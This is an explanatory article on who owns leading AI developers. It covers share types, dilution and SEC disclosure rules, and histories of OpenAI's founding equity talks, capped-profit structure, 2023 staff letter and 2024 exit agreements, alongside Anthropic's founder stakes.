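# Who owns the leading AI companies: the shares held by founders, staff and nonprofits

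## How ownership of an AI company is counted and made public

Founders, employees and investors own varying shares of the companies that build the most capable AI systems. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, is unusual because it began in 2015 as a charity with no owners, and a nonprofit still holds part of the business. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public for the first time. Alphabet, the parent of Google, and Meta, the parent of Facebook, have had public shareholders for many years.

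How a company divides its shares determines who gets rich if it succeeds. It also affects who can replace the managers, and what founders and staff personally stand to gain from a decision such as releasing a new model early. Most people see ownership reported as a single percentage in a news story, such as 3 percent for a founder or 15 percent for a big investor. That figure means little without its date and the total share count used to calculate it. It may also describe a share of either the money or the votes, which very different people can hold.

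### Shares, and promises of shares

A share is a unit of ownership in a company. Founders usually hold ordinary shares, which Americans call common stock. These normally carry a vote for the board of directors and sometimes a dividend, but their holders come last when someone buys the company or it closes down. Lenders and preferred shareholders collect in full before common shareholders get anything, as the SEC (2024) explains in a glossary for small businesses. (The SEC, or Securities and Exchange Commission, regulates American share markets, and most of the disclosure rules below are its rules.)

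Outside investors usually buy preferred shares, mainly for the liquidation preference, a right to get money back before common shareholders if the company is sold. Investors often express this preference as a multiple, where "1X" means that they recover the amount they invested before the founders receive anything. Preferred shares may also carry dividends, protection in later funding rounds, or a say over large transactions. Investors usually pay more for them than common shares would sell for, which matters when valuing a founder's stake.

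Staff mostly receive promises of future shares. An option is a right to buy a share later at a price fixed on the day of the grant, so it pays off only if the share rises above that price. Using this right is called exercising the option. A restricted stock unit, or RSU, is a promise to hand over a share once the employee has met set conditions, usually time served. SEC staff stress in a guide for startups that the recipient owns no shares on the day of the grant. Vesting, the process of earning the right to keep what was promised, commonly takes about four years, and someone who leaves halfway normally forfeits the rest.

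Two other instruments, warrants and convertible notes, are held mainly by outsiders. A warrant, much like an option, is a right to buy shares at a fixed price within a set period. StartEngine (2025), a funding platform, lists warrants among the usual parts of a company's share register. Companies tend to give them to lenders or business partners. A convertible note is a loan that can turn into shares, typically when the company next raises money. Until it converts, the note gives the lender no shares, and the number it will convert into may depend on a price that has not been set.

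There are two legitimate ways to count a company's shares. Shares outstanding are those that someone holds today. The fully diluted count adds the shares that the company has promised, as if every option, stock award, warrant and convertible note had already become a share. According to *Fully Diluted Shares*, an entry by the law firm Orrick, this count usually also includes shares that the company has set aside for staff but not yet granted.

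### An invented company in numbers

Suppose two founders start an AI company and issue themselves 8 million shares, which gives them 100 percent of it. They then set aside a pool of 2 million shares for staff options. In a later seed round, five funds together pay $25 million for 2.5 million new preferred shares, at $10 each. In a growth round after that, one large fund pays $140 million for 3.5 million new preferred shares, at $40 each. The founders never sell any shares.

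| Event | Founders' shares | All shares, fully diluted | Founders' percentage | Price per share | Founders' stake at that price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founding | 8 million | 8 million | 100% | none yet | – |
| Staff pool | 8 million | 10 million | 80% | none yet | – |
| Seed round | 8 million | 12.5 million | 64% | $10 | $80 million |
| Growth round | 8 million | 16 million | 50% | $40 | $320 million |

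This fall in percentage is called dilution. Each funding round multiplies every earlier holder's percentage by the old share count divided by the new one, so the founders go from 80 percent to 64 (80 × 10 ÷ 12.5) and then to 50 (64 × 12.5 ÷ 16). The staff pool shrinks in the same proportion, from 20 percent to 12.5.

Dilution can cause a loss, but selling new shares at a fair price doesn't reduce the value of existing holders' stakes on the day of the sale. Just before the seed round, 10 million shares at $10 each make the company worth $100 million, and the founders' 80 percent is worth $80 million. Just afterwards, the company has $25 million more in the bank and is worth $125 million, so the founders' 64 percent is still worth $80 million. The staff pool is different because the company gives up those shares mostly in exchange for work. The founders are betting that this work will add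 more value than the fifth of the company they gave up.

On the day after the growth round, the founders' 8 million shares can be reported as three different percentages. If no employee has exercised an option yet, only 14 million shares exist, and the founders own 57.1 percent of the shares outstanding. Fully diluted, which includes the whole option pool of 2 million shares, they own 50 percent. If the company has granted options on only 1.5 million of the pool shares, and the count leaves out the ungranted half million, they own 51.6 percent. All three figures are correct, but a reader who sees 57 percent in one year's newspaper and 50 percent in the next may conclude that the founders have sold shares or been diluted by new investors, when only the counting method changed.

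The $320 million figure is also less certain than it looks, because it values the founders' common shares at the price investors paid for preferred shares. If the company sold for $165 million, exactly the sum the investors put in, a 1X preference would give the investors all of it, and the founders would get nothing despite owning "half the company". In a $320 million sale, the founders would get about $115 million, or 36 percent (this treats the entire staff pool as shares and ignores what staff pay to exercise their options). They would get their full half only if the company sold for at least $640 million, the valuation of the growth round. The preference usually ends when a company lists on a stock exchange, since preferred shares normally convert into common shares at that point.

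### Value and votes

A holder's economic stake is the share of a company's value they can claim, and their voting power is the share of the votes they can cast. The two match when every share has one vote, as in many companies. Founders who want to raise a lot of money without losing control tend to avoid this arrangement.

Founders usually keep voting control through super-voting shares. If the founders in the invented example had ten votes per share and everyone else had one, the founders would cast 80 million of 86 million votes, or 93 percent, while owning 57.1 percent of the shares outstanding. They could also sell many of their shares and still hold a majority of the votes, as long as they kept more than one eleventh of all shares, or about 9.1 percent.

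Non-voting shares have a similar effect, by reducing the votes of other holders. If the growth fund had accepted non-voting shares and every other share had one vote, the founders would hold 76.2 percent of the votes. Business partners often hold non-voting stock. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a non-voting class held mainly by strategic partners, as well as classes that have votes but no claim on the company's value.

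Someone with most of the votes but a small economic stake can make decisions whose financial cost falls largely on other people. This arrangement can be meant to let a company put safety ahead of profit, or it can simply shield a founder from the other owners. An investor with a large economic stake and no votes has good reason to care about those decisions but can do little about them except complain or sell.

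### The ownership table in a prospectus

A private American company does not have to publish a list of its owners. It records each holder's name, class of security and number of shares in a capitalization table, or "cap table", which outsiders rarely see. The nearest public substitute is the beneficial ownership table in the prospectus, which the company has to file with the SEC when it decides to sell shares to the public. The company files the prospectus as Form S-1 and its final version as Form 424B4.

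An SEC rule called Item 403, reproduced by the legal publisher FindLaw, requires a company to list anyone it knows to own more than 5 percent of any class of its voting shares. The company must also list the holdings of each director and "named executive officer", and give a single total for all directors and executive officers together. Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026) describes the named executives as everyone who served as chief executive or finance chief during the year, the three best-paid other executive officers, and up to two people who would have been among those three had they not left the post.

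The federal rule, eCFR's *Determination of beneficial owner*, defines a beneficial owner as anyone who has or shares the power to vote or sell a share, whether or not that person would keep the money. A partner in a venture fund may therefore be listed beside millions of shares whose gains belong mostly to the fund's investors. Two people who share control of one block may each have it listed next to their name, so adding up the column can count the same shares twice.

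The rule also counts a person as owning any share they have the right to acquire within 60 days, whether by exercising an option or warrant or by converting a note. These shares are added to the total only when calculating that person's percentage, so percentages in the same table can have different denominators.

Suppose the invented company lists its shares, its preferred shares convert to common, and, for simplicity, it sells no new stock. Its head of research, who sits on the board, has options on 400,000 shares and could exercise 100,000 of them within 60 days. The table shows only those 100,000 shares, which are 0.7 percent of 14.1 million. Because that is below 1 percent, the company may print an asterisk instead. On a fully diluted basis, all 400,000 options come to 2.5 percent of the company.

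Restricted stock units (RSUs) follow the same logic. The SEC's guidance in *Item 403 of Regulation S-K* (2007) covers phantom stock units, which are similar. Companies count these units if the holder could leave today and receive the shares without further vesting. Companies don't count units that pay out only in cash, or in shares only if the company chooses. The table will therefore omit most of a recently hired senior employee's award, because it will vest well beyond 60 days.

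The table omits some owners entirely. For the invented company, it would list the founders, who own 57.1 percent between them, and the growth fund, which owns 25 percent. It would not name the five seed funds, which own 3.6 percent each. The staff pool makes up an eighth of the company fully diluted, but only the head of research's 100,000 shares would appear. Subtracting the listed holdings from the total leaves a remainder, but in a real company that remainder combines the shares of current employees, former employees and small investors, and the table doesn't separate them. The thresholds also rise in dollar terms as the company's value grows. At the $965 billion valuation that Anthropic had reached by June 2026, an owner could hold just under 5 percent, worth about $48 billion, without being listed.

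The 5 percent test can also leave out large owners because it covers only voting shares. If an outside company owned a tenth of an AI developer in non-voting stock, the developer would not have to list that company, though it could choose to.

Ownership figures can also take months to become public. Anthropic announced on 1 June 2026 that it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1. The public version followed on 26 October, and only then could outsiders see that the seven co-founders held about 240 million shares each, as Lichtenberg reported in *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (2026). Even a public S-1 is provisional, and Anthropic's left blank the price and the number of shares on sale. Disclosure improves after a listing because the company repeats the ownership table in its yearly documents for shareholders. In addition, SEC staff guidance explains that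 holders who already had more than 5 percent of a class of shares when the company registered it must file their own report, Schedule 13G.

The ownership table may soon name fewer people. In November 2026 the SEC (2026) proposed to reduce the named executives from five or more to two in most cases, the chief executive and the finance chief. Item 403 takes its list of executives from the pay rules, and the SEC's *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026) would also amend Item 403 itself. A highly paid president or chief scientist without a board seat could then be left out of the table. Outsiders would learn more about the two executives who remain. WilmerHale's *SEC Proposes Sweeping Overhaul of Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Requirements* (2026) describes a new table that would follow each stock award from grant until it vests, lapses or the executive exercises it.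 The current rules still apply. If the SEC adopted the change in 2027, Morrison Foerster expects that most companies would have to comply from 2029.

### The other routes

The prospectus has no separate line for the staff's shares, but the note on stock compensation, further back in the accounts, partly fills the gap. There the company reports how many options and RSUs are outstanding, how many it granted and cancelled during the year, and what they cost. This is often the best public evidence of how much stock employees as a group stand to receive. The note doesn't name them, though, and it can't be used to track the shares they already own, because vested shares look the same as any other common shares.

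The dollar figures in that note also go out of date, because companies value a stock award on the day they grant it. If the invented company had promised 100,000 RSUs when a share was worth $10, its accounts would record a cost of $1 million, spread over the vesting years. After the growth round the same units might be worth $4 million, but the recorded cost would still be $1 million.

An American nonprofit that owns part of an AI company files a yearly tax return, Form 990, which anyone may read. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that appoints the board of OpenAI's for-profit company, files one. The return shows what the nonprofit owned at the end of its year and what it paid its leading officers. With the usual extension, a nonprofit can file its December figures as late as the following November. The value given for a stake may differ from what investors were paying at the time, and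 the return does not show how the rest of the company is divided among its other owners.

Large listed companies that invest in AI developers disclose the value of their holdings in their accounts, but generally not the percentage they own. By April 2026, Amazon had reported holding $42.2 billion in Anthropic convertible notes and $32 billion in non-voting preferred shares, both measured when investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion (Nolan, 2026, *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic*). Amazon gave no percentage, but its stake is probably below the 19.5 percent obtained by dividing its $74.2 billion total by $380 billion. Amazon has not published the terms on which the notes become shares, and the estimates Nolan cites are in the mid-to-high teens.

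Court documents showed that Google held a stake of roughly 14 percent in Anthropic, with a contractual cap of 15 percent. Insiders can also testify under oath about their holdings, as Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, did about his own stake. Court evidence is among the most reliable available, since lying in court is a crime. But witnesses answer only what lawyers ask, and nobody updates a transcript after later funding rounds. If Anthropic issued new shares after the date of those documents and Google did not buy its proportional share, 14 percent overstates what Google held in 2026.

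The remaining sources are company announcements and leaks. An announcement is official, but the company chooses when to make it and which share count to use, and it need not publish the calculation behind the percentage. Leaked figures, often from an investor's papers or "a person familiar with the matter", are sometimes the only ones available for a private company. They seldom include the total share count used, and the person leaking them may want the stake to look large or small. Many stories give both a percentage and a dollar value, which readers can check by dividing the value by the percentage to get the implied company valuation. Nolan values Google's 14 percent at $135 billion, which implies a valuation of about $964 billion for Anthropic. That valuation dates the dollar figure to mid-2026, though the percentage may be older.

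## The first ownership bargains at OpenAI and Anthropic, 2015 to 2022

OpenAI began as a charity. A charity issues no stock, so nobody can own or sell a stake in it or take its surplus, and donors get no claim on what their money builds. *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman* (Field, 2026) quotes the founding papers that OpenAI filed in December 2015, under which it "is not organized for the private gain of any person".

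This meant OpenAI couldn't attract good researchers with shares in the company, as startups usually do. In June 2015, Sam Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator (YC), suggested to Elon Musk that researchers get a competitive salary and equity in YC instead, in a message collected in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. They could still get rich, but the money would be "uncorrelated to what they build", which Altman thought would remove some of the conflict of interest. Musk agreed to the whole plan, but by November he had doubts. He wrote that YC stock on top of a nonprofit salary "muddies the alignment of incentives", and that an ordinary company with a nonprofit beside it would probably be better.

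OpenAI went ahead with offering staff stock in other companies as a substitute. In February 2016 Greg Brockman, another co-founder, told Musk that the founding team earned $275,000 a year plus 0.25 percent of YC stock. New recruits got $175,000 and a bonus of about $125,000, which they could take in cash, in YC stock or in shares of SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. Brockman estimated that $125,000 of YC stock might be worth $750,000 by the time staff could sell it, about eight years later. One researcher OpenAI was trying to recruit earned $165,000 in cash and $600,000 in stock a year at Google.

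People paid this way gained nothing in particular if OpenAI rushed out a new system, but they also had little financial reason to stay. In January 2018 Brockman wrote to Musk that OpenAI was losing people almost entirely over pay.

Computing power was a much bigger expense than salaries. In a July 2017 email published by OpenAI (2024), the co-founder Ilya Sutskever guessed that the hardware for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that equals or surpasses people, would cost under $10 billion. The charity raised far less than that in donations, with less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from others, according to a company post that Fortune (2024) reported. Musk testified in April 2026 that he gave $38 million, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026).

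### The 2017 talks on a for-profit arm

By the summer of 2017 Musk, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever were all willing to create a for-profit company. They bargained over its shares and its board seats separately.

Musk wanted most of the shares. Shivon Zilis, who acted as go-between, told Brockman on 4 September that Musk sounded "fairly non-negotiable" about holding 50 to 60 percent. According to OpenAI, Musk said on one call that he didn't care about equity personally but needed $80 billion for a city on Mars. Zilis had reported in August that Brockman was fairly set on an equal split, but a draft ownership table from September, among the exhibits that Field lists, gave Musk 51.20 percent and the other three founders 11.01 percent each, with the rest for staff. Musk's adviser Jared Birchall described it as the table that Sutskever and Brockman were proposing, so they seem to have accepted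 a Musk majority by then.

Musk proposed a structure for the board in an email in the middle of the month. The first investors, mostly Musk, would appoint four directors. Holders of common stock would elect three, who in practice would be Altman, Brockman and Sutskever. Later investors and independent members would bring the board to about 12 seats, or more likely 16.

| Holder | Proposed economic stake | Board seats | Share of a 7-seat board | Of 12 seats | Of 16 seats |
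|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk | 51.20% | 4 | 57% | 33% | 25% |
| Altman, Brockman and Sutskever (each) | 11.01% | 1 | 14% | 8% | 6% |
| Staff | 15.77% | none | – | – | – |
| Later investors and independents | none yet | 0, 5 or 9 | 0% | 42% | 56% |

Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". He told the jury that his majority of the shares would change quickly too, as he expected new investors to dilute it. This is plausible, because selling outsiders even 2.5 percent of the enlarged company would have taken his 51.20 percent stake below half. But his four directors could have kept the board at seven members, and kept their majority, for as long as they liked. Under his rules, a new director needed the consent of all but one of the existing directors, so any two could block an appointment.

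On 20 September Sutskever and Brockman backed out. They wrote to Musk that the structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", whatever he intended at the time. They said they would happily give up their equity if working with him required it, and admitted that the prospect of money had made them careless about control: "we thought that our equity is good enough, so why worry?" In the same letter, they asked Altman why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him.

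Musk answered nine minutes later. He would stop funding OpenAI until they made a firm commitment to stay, and "Discussions are over."

The two sides still disagree about why the talks failed. Musk testified that the others went back on an agreement and really wanted "as much shareholder ownership as possible". OpenAI, in *The truth Elon left out* (2026), blames his demand for full control and says it was surprised when he was asked about succession and talked about his children controlling AGI. Altman repeated that story in testimony covered by Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

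Some evidence supports Musk. Brockman's private notes from September 2017 include the question "Financially, what will take me to $1B?", which Fortune (2026) quotes from a judge's order. With 11.01 percent, he would have needed the company to be worth about $9 billion. But founders who cared only about the size of their holdings would hardly have drafted a table giving someone else 51 percent, and the letter that ended the talks is mainly about control. OpenAI chose which emails to publish while it was fighting a lawsuit, though the emails date from 2017, long before the suit. A federal jury sided with OpenAI in 2026, according to KTVU's *Live updates*.

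Musk then proposed folding OpenAI into Tesla, his car company, but the others refused. They also considered raising $10 billion by selling a digital coin, but dropped the idea. Musk left the board in February 2018. OpenAI says it has since offered him equity more than once and he declined.

### The capped-profit company of 2019

In March 2019 OpenAI announced OpenAI LP, a limited partnership, in which a general partner runs the business and limited partners contribute to it and share the profits. The nonprofit was the general partner, and investors and employees were the limited partners. OpenAI (2019) called the partnership a "capped-profit" company.

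Investors and employees would collect their returns first, each up to a cap negotiated with OpenAI in advance. Everything above the caps would go to the nonprofit. For the first investors, who included Khosla Ventures and Reid Hoffman's charitable foundation, the cap was 100 times their investment. OpenAI expected to set lower multiples in later rounds, as the risk fell. Microsoft, which invested $1 billion later that year, was not in the first round (Fortune, 2019), so the 100-times cap did not automatically apply to it.

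Sacra's *OpenAI capped-profit compensation model* has early investors and employees paid before Microsoft, and the nonprofit last. OpenAI's 2019 announcement confirms that the nonprofit comes last but doesn't rank the limited partners against each other, so Microsoft's position is less certain.

TechCrunch illustrated the cap at the time with an investor who puts in $10 million and reaches the limit at $1 billion in returns. To see what the nonprofit would get, suppose the $10 million bought a right to 1 percent of everything OpenAI ever paid out, and that share was never diluted.

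| OpenAI's total payouts | 1 percent of that | The investor keeps | The nonprofit gets from this slice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $100 million | $100 million | nothing |
| $100 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion | nothing |
| $300 billion | $3 billion | $1 billion | $2 billion |
| $1 trillion | $10 billion | $1 billion | $9 billion |

Paying $10 million for 1 percent values the company at $1 billion, and the cap takes effect only once total payouts pass 100 times that, or $100 billion. An investor who made ten or fifty times their money would not reach it. The nonprofit's economic stake was therefore not a fixed percentage. Its share of this slice was zero if OpenAI did very well, and 90 percent if OpenAI became one of the most profitable companies in history. OpenAI said that if it succeeded, it expected to create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe investors and staff.

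The forum post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* cites 2023 reports in The Information and The Economist that the cap would rise by 20 percent a year from 2025, a change OpenAI had not acknowledged. At that rate, the $1 billion limit in the example would pass $2 billion after four increases and $6 billion after ten. An investment that grew more slowly than 20 percent a year would never reach its cap.

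OpenAI gave employees profit participation units, or PPUs, instead of shares. A PPU was a claim on part of the partnership's future profits. Employees made money from it if OpenAI distributed profits or if somebody bought the unit before then. It gave them no say in choosing the nonprofit's board, which controlled the partnership.

It is unclear how the cap applied to staff. A multiple of money invested makes sense for Khosla Ventures, but employees invest no money, so their cap needs another starting value, such as the value of their units on the day of the grant. The 2019 announcement says that employees' returns were capped too, but gives no multiple and no terms for vesting or resale. Sacra puts the cap for early employees at 100 times, the same as for the first investors. The forum post covers investors' caps in some detail but says that its author did not understand how employee equity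 worked.

PPUs made staff wealth depend on what staff built, reversing the idea Altman had started with in 2015. OpenAI had some protections against the resulting conflict of interest. Investors and employees signed papers accepting that the mission came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a stake at any one time. Only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where the interests of the limited partners and the mission might conflict, including every decision on payouts.

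These rules applied to the board but did little about the incentives of roughly 100 employees, whose PPUs would now be worth more if OpenAI became more profitable, at least up to the cap.

### Anthropic's seven equal founders

Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, left in December 2020. *Anthropic*, by Guo, Ao and colleagues, recounts that fourteen colleagues eventually followed him, including his sister Daniela. Amodei attributes the split to concerns about safety. The new company, Anthropic, was founded in 2021 as a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Its 2021 charter, quoted by Willison (2026), gave its purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity".

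A public benefit corporation has ordinary shareholders, and the form does not limit their profits. It also doesn't file a yearly nonprofit tax return, as Willison points out. Outsiders have had to work out Anthropic's early ownership mainly from charters filed in Delaware.

Amodei gave all seven Anthropic co-founders the same amount of equity. He told John Collison on the podcast Cheeky Pint that nearly everyone had warned him against having seven co-founders, and that the equal split drew even more criticism. He thinks it worked because several of them had known each other or worked together for years, which kept them "on the same page". He added that seven people who carry the company's values can pass them on to a much larger staff than one or two could.

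Amodei gave this explanation after his company had done very well, and it is more about why the arrangement held than why he chose it. Plenty of founding teams presumably trusted each other and fell out anyway. But he did give up shares by splitting them equally. Under OpenAI's 2017 draft, Musk would have had 4.65 times as much as each of the other founders. If Amodei had taken the same multiple, he would have held about 44 percent of the founders' combined stake instead of 14 percent. The seven founders still had nearly identical holdings when Lichtenberg reported on the 2026 prospectus.

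### How the founders' majority shrank

Notice.co's *Anthropic Report* (2024) lists, from corporate filings, the number of preferred shares Anthropic authorised in each round, which is the most its charter let it sell. The last column below compares these with Anthropic's total share count in spring 2023, estimated at about 356 million by dividing the reported $4 billion valuation by the $11.23 share price.

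| Round | Authorised shares | Price per share | Proceeds if all sold | Share of the 2023 total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Series A, May 2021 | 48.6 million | $2.57 | $125 million | 14% |
| Series B, April 2022 | 87.4 million | $11.23 | $982 million | 25% |
| Series C, spring 2023 | 39.8 million | $11.23 | $446 million | 11% |

If Anthropic sold all of these shares, outside investors held about 49 percent of the company by spring 2023, and founders and staff held the other 51 percent. The investors' share may have been lower, because companies often authorise more stock than they sell. But the insiders' share also included stock awarded to staff, so the seven founders had probably lost their joint majority by then, or were close to losing it. They were still far richer, because the share price more than quadrupled between the first two rounds.

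FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in November 2022, was an early outside investor in Anthropic. Its bankruptcy estate held roughly 8 percent of the company. Smalera (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1*, dates the investment to 2021 and says the estate sold the stake to institutional buyers in 2024 for a reported $884 million.

The $884 million may cover only part of the stake. Notice.co lists a later series of Anthropic stock at $30 a share, and at that price the sum would buy about 29 million shares. Those shares would be 8 percent of the company only if Anthropic had about 368 million in total. It already had nearly that many in spring 2023, and it then authorised at least 118 million more. Either the buyers got a large discount or the estate sold the rest separately.

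The founders' percentage stakes shrank when Anthropic issued shares to FTX. They did not recover when the FTX estate sold those shares, because the sale only transferred existing shares to new owners. The estate's creditors missed most of the later gains. Even a 2 percent stake would have been worth about $19 billion at the $965 billion valuation of May 2026.

Amazon and Google became Anthropic's largest corporate backers after 2022. According to Smalera, Amazon had invested $8 billion before it agreed in April 2026 to invest up to $25 billion more. Anthropic gave the two companies non-voting shares, which dilute the founders' financial stake but not their voting power. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, an analysis of the company's charter, quotes a clause that excludes non-voting preferred stock from the count in shareholder votes on certain changes.

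Non-voting stock adds only a little to the founders' voting power. If partners hold 15 percent of a company without votes, the other 85 percent carries all the votes, and a founder with 2 percent of the value casts about 2.4 percent of them. Amodei owned roughly 2 percent by August 2026, according to a person close to the company quoted in Weinberg and Pau (2026), *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. Non-voting stock kept two very large companies from gaining votes, but it could not restore the majority the founders had already sold.

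### A cap compared with a promise

Both companies wanted investors' money for work that was supposed to benefit everyone. OpenAI's contracts capped returns from the start and set aside anything above the caps for the public. Anthropic set no limit on anyone's returns. It divided the founders' shares evenly and came to rely on what shareholders would later give away. Fortune (2026) reported that all seven founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth and that the company has said it will match staff donations of shares.

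The Anthropic founders' 80 percent pledge is stricter than OpenAI's 100-times cap for any return below 500 times the original investment. An investor who makes 100 times their money loses nothing to the cap, and only one who would otherwise have made 500 times loses 80 percent. But the cap applied to all of OpenAI's investors and staff, while the pledge does not cover the gains of Anthropic's investors, who own far more of the company than the founders do.

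The cap was also set by contract, while the pledge depends largely on seven people keeping their word. But the parties to a contract can agree to change it, and OpenAI warned in 2019 that it might update its structure "as the world changes".

Neither bargain did much to weaken the usual financial incentives in the early years. Until their returns reached the cap, OpenAI investors gained as much from an extra dollar of profit as investors in any other startup. Anthropic's equal split didn't reduce the founders' combined gain from commercial success, but it meant that none of them had more shares at stake than the others when they disagreed about whether to release a model.

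## Staff shares in the OpenAI disputes of 2023 and 2024

By late 2023 the profit participation units (PPUs) that OpenAI gave its staff had made many of them rich on paper. Two disputes then put that money in doubt. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman while staff were waiting to sell some of their units. In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had been threatening to cancel the units of people who left without promising never to criticise it. Both disputes are some of the best public evidence on whether owning part of an AI company changes what its staff do.

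### Altman's dismissal and the staff letter

Four of the six directors (Ilya Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner) voted to dismiss Altman on 17 November 2023. They gave almost no explanation beyond saying he "was not consistently candid" with them.

Thrive Capital, an investment firm, was leading a tender offer at the time, in which staff could sell units at a set price. Fortune (2023) reported that the offer valued OpenAI at $86 billion and was due to end in early December, but the buyers had not yet paid. Earlier that year the press had valued OpenAI at $27 billion, so a unit had perhaps tripled in value within months. Fortune judged that the deal was "as good as dead" without Altman. Thrive kept preparing to buy, assuming it could lure him back, according to South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*.

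Offers from two other companies made quitting look much less risky to OpenAI's staff. Microsoft, which had pledged up to $13 billion to OpenAI, offered Altman and Brockman a new subsidiary to run and told the staff that it had jobs for all of them. *Sharks are circling OpenAI on the hunt for AI talent* (Jones, 2023) reported that Salesforce offered to match the staff's pay and equity.

By Monday more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter to the board. A day later Good Morning America's *Hundreds of OpenAI workers threaten to leave after Sam Altman ousted* (2023) put the number at 725 or more, about 94 percent. The signatories called the directors incapable of overseeing OpenAI and wrote that they "may choose to resign" and join Microsoft unless all the directors resigned and Altman and Brockman returned. They included Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal three days before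 he signed, and Mira Murati, whom the board had briefly made interim chief executive.

The directors held all the formal power, since PPU holders could not vote them out. The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) reported that they refused to give in at first, while a memo to staff described continuing talks on "mutually acceptable options". But without its staff, OpenAI would have been worth very little to the charity or anyone else. Altman returned five days after his dismissal, and Toner and McCauley left the board.

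### Why so many people signed

In a 2024 interview (examined in *An evaluation of Helen Toner’s interview on the TED AI Show*), Toner gave money as one reason, saying that some staff were "about to make a lot of money from this upcoming tender offer". The journalist Keach Hagey also cited money on the podcast *Artificial* (2024), after saying that staff found Altman inspiring and enjoyed building an important product. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* argues that the vast majority of staff preferred a traditional startup, partly because its commercial prospects would make their equity worth millions.

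Some signatories admitted that the threat was mostly a bluff. Best of AI, summarising a Business Insider report, says that most had no real interest in working for Microsoft. OpenAI salaries typically started at $300,000, with equity packages worth about $2 million over four years, so equity made up more than 60 percent of such an employee's pay. Microsoft had promised only verbally to match this, and some staff doubted that it would. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023) also mentions that staff expected a slower, more bureaucratic culture at Microsoft.

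Staff therefore had a financial reason to sign the letter but also one not to carry out its threat, since signing might save the tender offer and leaving would probably have ended it. The letter is good evidence that staff wanted Altman back, but much weaker evidence of how many would have left.

It is also hard to separate money from loyalty, since an early employee could feel grateful to Altman and also be richer because of him. Altman had no direct stake in OpenAI, but Bloomberg reported that he testified in 2026 that he had given employees equity interests of his own in OpenAI's early days, worth "a multiple" of the $3.75 million he donated to the charity.

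Some staff may have signed out of fear. Toner said that staff had seen Altman retaliate against critics, and that those with bad experiences of him were afraid to object once his return looked likely. Business Insider's sources also described pressure to sign. McCauley testified in May 2026 that directors had heard reports of Altman and Brockman calling employees to say "There's been an evil coup", according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher who had refused to sign, in 2024. He attributes this mainly to a security memo he had shared with the board, while OpenAI accused him of leaking information. Zvi sets out Aschenbrenner's account in *OpenAI #8* and warns that it is only one side of the story.

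Employees also had a reason to sign that was unrelated to pay or fear. In the letter, they complained that the directors had never provided written evidence for their allegations, despite many requests. A reasonable employee with no units might have signed because the board had removed the chief executive and wouldn't explain why.

The public counts give only totals, so they can't show which of these motives mattered most. Comparing staff who were about to sell units with recent recruits who had none to sell would help. Only about 45 of the 770 staff didn't sign, so if 200 had been too new to sell anything in December, at least 155 of those must have signed. In that case, the cash from that sale can't have been everyone's motive. But new recruits also expected to earn units over the next four years, and those would have been worth little if the company collapsed.

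The law firm WilmerHale, which OpenAI's next board hired to review the events, found that the directors had dismissed Altman because they no longer trusted him. According to OpenAI's summary of the review, they did not dismiss him over concerns about product safety or the pace of development, so the staff's letter should not be read as a vote for speed over safety. However, Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's preparations for very powerful AI, testified that the new directors lacked the safety experience of the directors they replaced. OpenAI dissolved her team about a year after the board changed.

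### The exit agreements

Several people left OpenAI in the months that followed, but almost none explained why. In May 2024, Vox found one reason for their silence. Departing staff had to sign a general release, giving up legal claims against the company, and the papers that came with it included a lifelong non-disparagement promise, which barred them from criticising OpenAI. The first Vox article, in a passage that Willison quotes, said that even acknowledging the agreement's existence would break it.

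OpenAI enforced these terms with equity that people had already earned. Under contract law, each side must normally receive something in exchange for its promise, called consideration. Many companies offer departing staff extra money for their silence. OpenAI instead offered to let its departing staff keep their vested units, which most assumed they already owned. A California employment lawyer told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

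The power to do so came from the founding papers of the holding company through which staff owned their units. These, together with the exit documents, gave OpenAI several ways to put pressure on a leaver:

| Term | Effect on a leaver | OpenAI's position by 22 May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Sign the release within 60 days | Vested units vanish without a signature | OpenAI would never take away vested equity |
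| Never criticise OpenAI | Breaking the promise could cost the leaver all vested units | OpenAI would drop the clause and free former staff from it, unless the promise was mutual |
| Never reveal the agreement | Leavers could not warn colleagues about the terms | Its statement did not mention this clause |
| OpenAI may cut a dismissed employee's vested units to zero | A dismissal could wipe out years of pay | The general promise on vested equity appears to cover this |
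| OpenAI decides who may sell in a tender offer | A leaver could own units but have no way to sell them | Former staff had always sold at the same price, and OpenAI expected this to continue |

The last of these terms could harm staff nearly as much as cancellation. OpenAI was private, so staff could not sell their units on a stock exchange, and units they could not sell were little use to anyone who needed the money to buy a house. One former employee hired a lawyer and refused to sign. In its next set of papers, OpenAI dropped the threat to cancel his units and warned that he would be shut out of future tender offers.

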